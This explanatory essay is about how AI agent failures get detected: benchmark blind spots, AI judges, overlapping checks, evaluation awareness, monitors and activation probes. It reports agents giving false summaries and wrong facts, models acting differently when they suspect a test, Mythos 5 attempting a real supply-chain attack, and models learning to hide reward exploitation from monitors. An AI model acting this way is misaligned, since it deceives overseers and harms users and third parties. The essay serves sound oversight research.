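On the retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi by the benchmark's measure but fell behind once the researchers excluded corrupt successes. Excluding them also lowered measured reliability. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

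In one airline task, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, so the run passed. A colleague who trusted the summary might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

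Another agent moved a traveller to the correct flights, and the database matched the target. But the agent had told the traveller that the second flight left at 5 pm, when the airline's data listed 11 pm. The database can't reveal this mistake, because the reservation would be the same if the agent had given the right time. The transcript contains both times, so a judge who compared them could find it. Later observation of the world might also reveal it, if the traveller arrived at the airport six hours early and complained.

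A third case shows that the target state set by the designers can be wrong even when the database accurately records what happened. A simulated customer wanted to cancel or change her ticket, but the rules didn't allow either. The agent refused and offered to book her a new flight for $186, which was allowed. Her message accepting the offer also contained the signal that ended the conversation, so the agent never made the booking. The run passed because the database hadn't changed, but it would have failed if the agent had booked the flight.

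A run failed whether the agent misdescribed a baggage rule or made a change the airline had forbidden, so the range of 27% to 78% doesn't measure how often agents did serious harm. The verdicts came from an AI judge. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model, but that review couldn't find violations the judge had missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have affected its comparison with the other two models.

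### Late results and uncertain causes

Even a reliable instrument may need years and many participants to give a useful result. One example is a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, which enrolled its participants in 2021 and 2022.

The trial randomly split about 106,000 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the trial's three analyses in order.

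| Analysis | With AI, per 1,000 women | Without AI, per 1,000 women | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) |
| Cancers found at screening, all women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, all women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

An *interval cancer* is one that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. Researchers need to count these cancers to calculate what share of all cancers screening caught, so they had to wait for them to appear. With AI, screening caught 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5%, compared with 73.8% in the control group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported these results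 in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. An AI developer who waited that long would probably get results for a model it had already replaced.

The 12% difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was worse by more than 20%, and the interval excludes that. The trial could not establish whether AI reduced interval cancers.

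This is a problem of sample size. The groups had roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, so the result rests on a difference of about 11 women. If the true rates are 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, a standard approximation gives the number of women each group would need for an 80% chance of a significant result:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.00155 + 0.00176) / (0.00176 − 0.00155)² ≈ 590,000

The whole trial would need about 1.2 million women, 11 times as many as it had. Comparing rare outcomes takes many participants, even when everyone agrees on how to measure those outcomes.

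The early and late results also measure different things. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the later rate of interval cancers was only about 0.2 lower. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed during the follow-up period if screening had missed them. Finding them early may have helped those women later, or some of the cancers might never have harmed them. Sánchez notes that the trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so its results can't settle this.

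Because the women were randomly assigned to groups, the researchers could attribute a significant difference in detection to AI-supported screening as a whole. They couldn't attribute it to the AI's sorting alone or to its help with detection alone, since every woman in the AI-supported group had both.

Causes are harder still to assign in a single case. Suppose AI-supported screening finds a woman's cancer. Her medical record would be the same whether or not two radiologists working without AI would have found it too. Her later health cannot show whether they would have, because nobody can go back and screen her the other way. The effect on an individual therefore cannot be observed, although a large enough trial can estimate the average effect on a group.

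Most evidence about AI agents in use has no control group. If an agent advises a company on prices and sales rise, the cause might be the advice, a competitor's mistake or good weather. A bigger sales database wouldn't separate these explanations. To test the advice, the company could follow it in half of its shops, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Even then, a rise in sales would reflect the combined effect of perhaps hundreds of recommendations, some of them bad.

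Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay, noting that a new drug still needs trials that can't be finished overnight, however much AI helps to design the drug. They suggest that such delays could slow AI self-improvement. They also concede that agents pursuing long-term goals in the world would give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

### Outcomes that nobody can safely wait for

Some failures would be obvious in the world but too harmful to use as feedback. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discuss this in relation to *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. Before each release, researchers would estimate the probability that the new agent is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

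The most direct test would be to put the agent in a position to cause serious harm and see whether it did. Researchers can't safely do that with a sufficiently advanced system, so they must rely on substitutes. Bowkis and colleagues mention tests of honesty, measurements inside the network, and experiments on weaker models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the agent, and a mistake in that judgement may go unnoticed until after release.

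Developers can make a model more capable by training it, measuring its score on a benchmark, changing the training and trying again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks safe feedback of this kind, because the event that reveals an assessment was too optimistic might itself be a catastrophe.

Silver and Sutton are more hopeful about correction. They imagine a system whose reward is the number of paperclips it makes, and suggest that people could change the reward at the first signs of concern, long before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources. The disagreement depends largely on whether a failure gives a recognisable warning while people can still reverse it. Wrong refunds from a customer-service agent probably meet this condition, because customers complain and the company can repay them. An agent that behaves well until it has the means to do serious harm may give no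 such warning.

Safe tests can still provide evidence about rare failures, but they need to be very numerous. If n independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about one in 3,300. At a million tasks a day, the agent could fail about 300 times a day without contradicting the test results. More runs would lower this limit, but the calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in use as it does in tests, and no number of test runs can establish that.

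### When a model suspects a test

A model may recognise a test from its contents, for instance because the company in it has an implausible name. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as the ability to recognise when one is being tested. A model may mention its suspicion in its reasoning, or the suspicion may be detectable only in its network's activity. The most important property for interpreting a test is *evaluation invariance*, the degree to which the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being evaluated.

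If a model can recognise tests, evaluators may underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, it will misbehave in 3% of all tests. If it recognises every test, it will never misbehave in one, whatever its real rate is, and its results will be identical to those of a model that always behaves well. Better sensors inside the test wouldn't help, because the misbehaviour wouldn't occur there.

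Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that examine the model's internal activity. According to cheema's post, an AI judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more meant that the tools had connected the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 received such a rating in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

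The post criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, evaluators can't use the 43% to correct the other test results. A model that recognises a test might become more careful, or it might only organise its files differently. Evaluators could learn more by comparing results from more and less realistic versions of the same task, although the model might still recognise even the realistic version as a test.

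Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by planting harmful code in software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

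Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as unreal. The July incident is a good reason to follow this advice, because the model also reasoned then that its targets were simulated when they were real.

The remaining option is to watch systems in actual use, where a model that suspects it is being tested would be wrong. This avoids the need for a convincing simulation, but failures then affect real people. Overseers can have one AI model monitor another, as OpenAI does with its coding agents. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

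## Using several channels together

Suppose a traveller would accept either a morning or an evening flight. The agent reports that it booked the morning flight, but the airline's database holds a reservation for the evening one. The message and the reservation each look like a success on their own, so a judge needs both to see that the traveller will turn up at the wrong time.

A failed run f can therefore escape a judge who uses channels C₁ and C₂ only if a single successful run s matches it in both:

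C₁(s) = C₁(f) and C₂(s) = C₂(f)

A failure escapes only if it lies in the blind spot of every channel used, since any channel that reveals it rules out a success that would leave the same evidence. Comparing the channels can still reveal some failures that lie in all of their blind spots. Neither the message nor the database reveals the wrong flight time on its own, but no success leaves that message together with that reservation. The disagreement doesn't reveal which source is wrong, though, because the airline might have moved the traveller to the evening flight after the agent's report.

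### What two checks can miss together

Checks also miss failures that their evidence reveals, so it helps to count misses as well as blind spots. Suppose a test suite misses 20% of failures, a reviewer of transcripts misses 30%, and a run has to pass both. Then

P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(reviewer misses, given that the tests missed)

Of every 100 failures, 20 get past the tests. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the tests' misses, the reviewer misses 30% of those 20, so six failures get past both. If the reviewer misses all 20, adding the reviewer catches no additional failures.

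| How the misses are related | Missed by both, out of 100 failures |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 |
| They are independent | 6 |
| Ten failures escape both checks, and the other misses are independent | About 12 |
| The reviewer misses everything the tests miss | 20 |

Extra checks help least when all the checks miss some of the same failures. If ten of 100 failures can't be detected by either the tests or the reviewer, adding another check that can't detect them will leave at least ten undetected.

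Combining checks can also increase false alarms. If two checks each wrongly reject 5% of good runs, requiring both to pass rejects between 5% and 10% of them.

### Ten questions about a shopping trip

*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, the September 2026 study that rebuilt shopping carts from tool results, also compared what different collections of evidence can settle. In its simulated shop, a language model plays a customer with a hidden list of products to buy, and software fixes in advance when the customer will ask for each one. The researchers considered four collections:

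- the final cart, with a comparison against the hidden list
- the transcript, with all messages, tool calls and results, but not the hidden list
- the environment state, which adds the hidden list, the product catalogue and the reason the conversation ended
- the full simulator record, which adds the schedule of requests, the tool calls the simulator expected and its ratings of the customer's frustration

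In the table below, "rule" means a fixed rule can settle the question, "model" means an AI model can answer it from relevant evidence, and "inferred" means the evidence needed to verify an answer is missing.

| Question | Final cart | Transcript | Environment state | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cart match the list exactly? | Rule | Inferred | Rule | Rule |
| Is something missing, or did the agent add too much? | Rule | Inferred | Rule | Rule |
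| How far did the agent get before the end? | – | Inferred | Rule | Rule |
| Did it carry out the actions it announced? | – | Rule and model | Rule and model | Rule and model |
| Were its prices, stock figures and totals right? | – | Inferred | Rule and model | Rule and model |
| Does the catalogue support its descriptions? | – | Inferred | Model | Model |
| Did it run out of turns, or did the customer give up? | – | Inferred | Rule | Rule |
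| How frustrated was the customer? | – | Inferred | – | Model |
| Were its tool calls appropriate? | – | Inferred | Inferred | Rule and model |
| Did its searches find what the customer had asked for so far? | – | Inferred | Inferred | Rule |

The final cart settles two of the ten questions, the transcript settles one, the environment state settles seven, and the full record settles all ten. These counts come from the researchers' classifications and don't measure how often a judge would be right.

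The transcript's low count is a little misleading. A verifier can rebuild the cart from the transcript's tool results, but can't compare it with what the customer wanted without knowing the goal. The final-cart collection includes that comparison. Much of the difference therefore comes from knowing the goal, not from looking at the world instead of the transcript. The verifier also needs to know when the customer made each request, since a search at turn 2 hasn't failed just because it didn't find something the customer first mentioned at turn 9.

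Individual trials show what each source adds. One agent filled the cart exactly right but had described some liquorice as "slightly crunchy" when the catalogue called it chewy. The cart can't reveal this error, because the customer chose a different product. Another agent said it had added a cap and a beanie, but the tool record shows that it had not yet made any call to add them. A third put everything the customer wanted in the cart, but the cart held 28 different products when the list had 15.

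The eight agents in the study filled between 30% and 57% of carts exactly. Qwen3.5-35B found the most wanted items but tended to add unwanted ones. Qwen3-30B made the fewest tool calls and ran out of turns in 63% of trials. These diagnoses come from an unusually cooperative setting, where the customer's wishes never changed and the simulator sometimes made up for a poor search by naming the exact product.

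### Judges that can inspect the environment

Extra evidence is useful only if the judge uses it well. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 516 recorded runs of 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. Some judges had only the record of the run, while others could use tools to browse the web or inspect a copy of the final state, which the researchers restored by repeating the agent's actions.

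Access raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. But F1 combines two kinds of error, and an overseer may care much more about accepting failures than about rejecting successes. On file tasks, access reduced the share of successful runs that DeepSeek rejected from 30% to 9%, but DeepSeek still accepted 49% of failed runs, compared with 50% without access. On spreadsheets, access reduced the share of failed runs that GPT-5-mini accepted from 37% to 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 with access.

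Most of DeepSeek's mistakes on file tasks were judge errors. About 56% came from misreading tool output and 37% from poor reasoning about correct evidence. In one example, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge found that a copy of each file was still in the original folder and recognised that the task might forbid this, but passed the run because it considered the agent's interpretation "defensible".

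More evidence can make a judge less accurate. On word-processing tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 76.9 with screenshots, 72.2 with a text description of the screen's elements and 54.5 with both. The comparison used only 24 runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The theoretical guarantee that extra evidence never hurts doesn't cover a judge that is distracted by it.

Sauron, the judge built by Sanayei and colleagues, tries to reduce such errors by separating the search for evidence from the verdict. An investigator model queries the final state and the record of the run, then proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate step checks each claim against its source. For example, it rejects a claim that a lookup returned $200 if the record shows $250. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

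The team tested this on 637 pairs of runs in which only one version had a planted fault. The last two columns of the table give the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate for two types of fault where the agent's account and the final state disagree.

| Judge | Evidence | Faults detected | False alarms | Agent's claims contradict the state | Action silently changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
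| Sauron | State and record | 97% | 2% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gandalf, with the record added | State and record | 74% | 7% | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Autorubric, with the record added | Record | 84% | 13% | −0.94 | −0.20 |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 58% | 50% | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Gandalf had both sources, so its poor results on these faults suggest that it failed to compare them. Autorubric had no access to the state, but that alone can't explain its score of −0.94. A judge that saw the same evidence in both versions would score about zero on average, so something in Autorubric's evidence must have differed between the versions and pointed the wrong way.

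In a separate test, removing the record lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15, the largest loss from any change the team tried. The planted faults came from templates, so the results don't establish how Sauron would do against an agent trained on its verdicts. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text the agent wrote into a file or a message can still mislead Sauron.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each requirement with the evidence needed to verify it, either "record" for the recorded tool calls or "world" for the state the agent delivered, including artifacts such as code. A "world" requirement supported only by the record stays "unverified". To keep the agent from narrowing the goal to something like passing the supplied tests, one model writes the final requirements from the task and basic facts about the starting state, without access to the agent's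 work.

The researchers used the system to pick the best of five runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. On the 36 tasks where some runs had passed and others had failed, it picked a passing run 30 times. A judge that used the same model but only read transcripts did so 24 times. That judge's best published result, with a different model, was about 28. A tie for first place counted as correct if any of the tied runs had passed, which may have favoured a system that gives many runs the same verdict.

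The system also rejected a program that had passed the official tests. The program had to perform a calculation on matrices, but the two correctness tests tried only one matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer did not meet the accuracy condition in the task's instructions. Such thorough verification took tens of minutes per run, while producing a run took about three minutes.

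### Runs that no check flagged

Adding checks one at a time shows how much each contributes. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) did this with 456 customer-service runs from the telecom part of τ²-bench.

| Check added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far | Flagged by this check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own check | A wrong final state or a missing required action | 231 | 7 |
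| Rule checker | Violations of 19 company rules in the record | 391 | 95 |
| Support checker | Actions that contradict what the agent had read | 401 | 5 |
| Early-warning monitor | Patterns that usually come before a failed result | 407 | 6 |

In one run, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway, against company rules. The benchmark passed the run because it required only a transfer to a human colleague, which had taken place. The agent had a record of an ended contract in 32 runs and restored the line in 30 of them. The benchmark passed 22 of those 30.

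Another agent broke no rule but acted against the information it had. It read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes of data, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them a $2 top-up. The rule checker accepted the sale because the rule only required the agent to check usage before selling data, but the support checker flagged it.

A flag doesn't prove a serious failure, since some of the rules concern routine steps such as checking a phone's status bar. The lack of a flag in the other 49 runs doesn't prove good behaviour either. Huang points out that all four checks would miss a failure that none of them targets. For example, none of them compared the recorded contract date with the true one. An agent could also mislead a customer by choosing which true facts to mention, and each fact would pass. Other properties, such as whether an agent treats two similar customers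 alike, can only be judged across several runs.

### Channels with a common cause

Huang's results also show that two checks can be less independent than they look. If the rule checker and the benchmark's check flagged runs independently, about 171 runs would be flagged by both, and the actual number was 178. For the early-warning monitor and the benchmark's check, the expected overlap was 93 runs and the actual overlap was 161. Those two checks together missed 203 runs, compared with about 135 if they were independent.

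Huang trained the monitor on the benchmark's verdicts, so the two don't provide fully independent evidence, even though the monitor reads the record of the run and the benchmark checks the result. The monitor learned to predict what the benchmark would fail, and it flagged none of the 30 runs that restored a line with an ended contract. A version trained on violations of the rule against restoring such lines caught 22 of the 30, though most of its alarms were false.

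Repeating similar runs creates the same problem. One rule had no violations in any of the 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the violation rate would be below 0.66% with 95% confidence. But they came from 114 tasks with four attempts each. Huang's more cautious calculation treats each task as one observation, which raises the limit to 2.6%.

An agent can also be the common cause of agreement between channels. Suppose a coding agent believes that every fourth year is a leap year, and writes both a function and its tests from that belief. The code, the test results and the agent's report will agree, but they will all be wrong about 2100, which is not a leap year. If an agent keeps the only log of its actions and also tells the customer what happened, the log and the customer's thanks both depend on the agent. Someone who can check the result independently is a better source, which may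 be why false successes were so rare in the telecom tasks that Advani studied.

Sun and colleagues found this kind of circularity in their own verifier. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and return the fifth. It returned the wrong one, but the verifier accepted it after checking it against the agent's own ranking. A stronger model in the same role declined to confirm the answer. In another task, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and both models accepted a faulty result because they compared it with the database the agent had repaired. Avoiding both mistakes would require a standard that doesn't come from the agent.

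The judges can also be a common cause. In the shopping study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, predicted which tool calls the agent should make, and served as the main judge. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rescore 300 trials. The two models agreed closely on whether tool calls were correct (correlation 0.92), but much less on whether the agent had asked for clarification when it should have (0.49).

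Training can make a channel less useful even if it was independent at first. In the earlier example, the test suite misses 20% of failures, the reviewer misses 30%, and their misses are independent. Before training, the reviewer catches 70 of every 100 failures. If developers then train the agent until the reviewer approves every run, training might prevent those 70 failures, or it might only change how they look in the transcript.

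| Effect of training | Failures left | Caught by the reviewer | Caught by the tests | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 70 | 80 | 6 |
| Prevents the failures the reviewer caught | 30 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Only hides them from the reviewer | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

The reviewer's approvals are the same after either kind of training. The tests can distinguish the two, but only because the developers didn't train on the test results too. This is a good reason to keep at least one source of evidence out of training.

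A model could realistically hide misbehavior from a monitor. Sanayei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others in which models trained against monitors of their written reasoning could learn to hide that they were exploiting flaws in the scoring. In their experiments, Anwar and colleagues likewise found that rewarding a model for a monitor's approval made the monitor less accurate.

### Activity inside the network

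Some faults may leave no trace in any of the three channels. Suppose two agents have each booked 1,000 flights correctly, but one would misuse a traveller's card if it were sure nobody was checking. They differ in *disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way under conditions that haven't arisen yet. Their transcripts, their products and the state of the world could be identical so far. But if the agents run on the same software and would respond differently to the same input, their networks must differ, so model internals are a fourth source of evidence.

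The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report by Taylor and colleagues lists five sources of oversight signal, including model internals. These only partly overlap with the three channels covered here (transcripts, artifacts and the world).

| Source in the report | Place among transcript, artifact and world |
|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Any of the three, depending on how the evidence reaches the judge |
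| Chain-of-thought reasoning (the model's written working) | Transcript |
| Internal activations and circuits | None of the three |
| Memory architectures | Transcript if the memories are readable text in the record, otherwise closer to internals |
| Honesty training | A way to get more truthful statements, which then appear in the transcript |

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, and *circuits* are groups of connected parts that carry out some function. A simple way to read activations is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

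score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. For a deception probe, these examples would be activations recorded during honest and deceptive answers.

Reading an agent's activations could reveal a motive it never writes down, such as wanting to please the user's boss by recommending a hotel the boss likes. It might also reveal that the agent is looking for signs of supervision before it has done anything wrong. The agent doesn't compose its activations the way it composes a report, so this evidence doesn't depend on its willingness to describe itself. Training could still alter the activations, and a probe used as a reward could lose its value as evidence, just as a transcript reviewer used that way can.

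Probes also depend on the other channels for their labels. Researchers train a probe on examples of deception they have already identified, usually from what a model said or did. If those examples leave out a type of deception, the probe may miss it, as Huang's monitor missed the restored phone lines. A disposition that has never affected behaviour supplies no examples. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and test whether their tools find it, but a planted fault may look different inside the network from one that arose in ordinary training.

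A dormant disposition may also have little effect on the activations in an ordinary run. Finding it could require an input that triggers it, or an analysis of the network's weights. In a personal comment published with the summary by Taylor and colleagues, Jordan Taylor writes that problems the model isn't aware of, such as isolated backdoors, are usually much harder to catch. In the extreme case, no efficient search would find the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, even with access to the whole network.

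Taylor and colleagues drew on the research literature, their own analysis and interviews with 25 experts. They consider written reasoning the most informative signal for monitoring at present, and describe monitoring actions alone as a minimum that isn't sufficient. Developers had started to use simple probes in some products. More advanced tools had a role in experimental audits but weren't mature enough for broad use where safety depended on them. Taylor and colleagues identify more than 20 ways current oversight could degrade, and conclude that model internals are a promising backstop but can't yet make up for losses in other channels.

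Even with better tools for reading a model's internals, overseers would still need to check what happened in the world. In the case of the dropped booking, a perfect reading of the agent's network would show only that the agent had good reason to believe the airline's confirmation.
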